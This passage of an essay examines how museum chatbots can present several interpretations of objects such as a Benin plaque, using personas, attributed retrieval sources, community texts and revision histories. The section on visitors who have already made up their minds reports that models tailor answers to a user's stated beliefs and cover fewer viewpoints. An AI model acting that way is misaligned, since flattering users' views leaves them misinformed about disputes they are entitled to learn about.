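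The profile is a stereotype, with sample phrases about indigo dye and the moon's blessing. A museum that used a similar profile for the Benin plaque would be inventing statements for a fictional Edo elder when real elders could give their own views.

The effect also depended on the model. With Mama Zola, the score for understanding Chinese painting rose by 2.4 points for Qwen, hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and fell by 0.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. All five top combinations included the reference notes, so the notes may have helped more than the personas. Testing the notes and the personas separately would settle this.

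Personas seem more useful for keeping interpretations separate. For *SimViews* (2025), Su, Liu and colleagues built a virtual museum with two exhibits that scholars interpret in conflicting ways. One is *Lion Attacking a Dromedary*, a nineteenth-century display of stuffed animals that contains human remains. The researchers took views of it from published work and gave them to three talking characters: an aesthetician, an ethicist and a biologist. Twenty people each visited one exhibit with separate characters and the other with a single guide who explained all the views in turn.

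People recalled the viewpoints better when separate characters presented them than when a single guide did, with average scores of 3.21 and 2.43. They did slightly worse on facts with separate characters, scoring 41.5 out of 50 compared with 43.5. One participant couldn't always tell which viewpoint the single guide was explaining. The sample was small and the scores varied widely, so the difference in recall may be smaller than it looks.

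One participant trusted the characters more because they were "professionals in their respective fields". The characters were software, but their views came from scholars, so it would be more honest, and no harder to follow, if each character named the scholar.

### Several attributed sources

A retrieval system can present more than one interpretation by fetching passages from several collections and naming who wrote each one. For Benin, much of the material already exists. The Digital Benin website collects records of more than 5,000 objects from museums around the world, along with Edo names for them and recorded oral history.

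Adding more sources to the index isn't enough, because the program can still draw every passage from the largest kind of source. Suppose an index has 1,000 passages about Benin plaques, 900 of them from European and American museum catalogues, and the program fetches five. If every passage were equally likely to match the question, all five would come from those catalogues 59% of the time (0.9 to the power of 5). Taking the best one or two passages from each kind of source fixes this, but an editor has to decide what the kinds are.

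The records also need to identify whose view they contain. *Preserving contextual information in cultural heritage metadata through multidimensional knowledge graphs* (2026) describes several formats for this. One marks which linguistic or cultural community's viewpoint a set of terms reflects, and another records who made a claim and who checked it. With this information, a program could distinguish the view of the oba's court from that of a collector's catalogue without having to infer the source from the text.

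There is little evidence yet on whether this changes what visitors think. The closest comes from SimViews, whose characters drew on published scholarship. The drawbacks are easier to foresee. The museum needs permission to use other people's writing, and it gives up some control over what visitors are told. London Museum kept outside texts out of Clio to avoid losing that control. Several sources may also repeat the same mistake, as the writers who trusted Schapiro's dates did.

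### Texts written by communities

The New-York Historical Society asked people with a connection to its pictures to write about them. Huang and Liem describe one example, a painting by Gifford Beal of a carriage driver in a top hat. The curator's text introduces the painter and the history of carriage tours in Central Park. Next to it, a man who drives a carriage there writes from his own experience about spring and working in the park in warm weather.

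The obvious people to ask about the Benin plaque include the brass casters of Igun Street in Benin City, whose guild once worked for the oba and still casts brass. A caster could explain which parts were difficult to make. One caster can't speak for the guild, let alone for Edo people, but a signed explanation is clearly one person's view, unlike one that begins "the Edo believe".

A chatbot should quote a text like the caster's account instead of rewriting it. For *Polytropos* (2026), researchers had models describe cultural objects, then turned the descriptions back into images. People recognised the culture more often from these images than from photographs of the real objects, but they almost never recognised the particular object. The models' descriptions had included more typical features of the culture than curators' descriptions do. A paraphrase of the caster's account could similarly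 replace his own experience with a paragraph about "ancient tradition". *Polytropos* recommends that future tests include descriptions by the communities the objects came from.

This is the slowest method because the museum has to find people, pay them and agree with them on what the chatbot may do with their words, including what is restricted and must be left out. A museum could do this for a few dozen objects a year, but not for 68,000.

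### Signatures, revisions and corrections

Every text could list its author, date and changes, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The visitors who tried ArtiQ mostly preferred an artist's revisions to the chatbot's drafts. This is some evidence that a human check improves the text, but it doesn't show that people read the author's name.

Huang and Liem argue that museums should stop claiming to be neutral and say that they offer one perspective among others. The Rijksmuseum's changing presentation of its picture of Isabella shows how this can work over time. The dispute about the title led the museum to review other terms in its texts. It now writes "enslaved" instead of "slaves" and avoids calling things "exotic" because they depart from a European norm. Visitors learn more from such a change if they can see the old wording, the new wording and the reason.

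A public history would also help if a government or donor quietly had a label changed. If a museum deleted "looted" from its label for the plaque, a chatbot whose index included the earlier version and its date could report the change.

Corrections also need to outlast a single conversation. A "report this" button that sends the answer and its sources to a named member of staff would make that possible, as long as someone has time to read the reports. A museum with tens of thousands of AI texts may not have enough staff time for this. If reports go unanswered, the button is worse than none because it suggests that somebody has checked the texts.

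### Visitors who have already made up their minds

All of these methods work less well if the chatbot tailors its answers to please the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with the range of claims people made in real discussions. The models covered less of that range when given the user's beliefs. Someone who writes "I think the bronzes are safer in London, tell me about this plaque" may get less of the case for returning it than someone who just asks about the plaque.

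Personalisation could permanently limit visitors to one interpretation, because an app that remembers a visitor's opinion can apply it to every object. In *From Galleries to Generators*, Kist argues that chatbots should borrow from museums, which often place different voices side by side without merging them or claiming to be neutral. She also recommends short personal stories, which may open people to another view more gently than a counterargument does, though a moving story can be as one-sided as a bad label. Kist presents her proposals as a provocation and offers no data.

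A simple rule would be to let visitors set the language, length and difficulty of an answer, but not whether the chatbot mentions a dispute. A ten-year-old and a curator need different explanations of 1897, but the chatbot shouldn't leave it out for either of them because they seem unlikely to enjoy it.

### Alternatives that nobody opens

In the experiment with poems, readers often looked only at the interpretation already on display, so even good alternatives may go unread if readers have to click a button to see them. A museum that adds an "other perspectives" tab may offer several interpretations while most of its visitors still see only one.

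The characters in SimViews also talked to each other, so visitors could overhear a disagreement without asking for it. Of the 20 visitors, 15 joined in, and some said the conflict drew them. The appeal might fade after many exhibits, and a gallery where many phones played arguments aloud would be too noisy, but the same idea works in text if the disagreement comes first.

Presenting more than one interpretation doesn't need much space. The single sentence "Brass casters made this plaque for the oba's palace, and British troops took it in 1897" introduces two of the three readings before anyone has to press anything.
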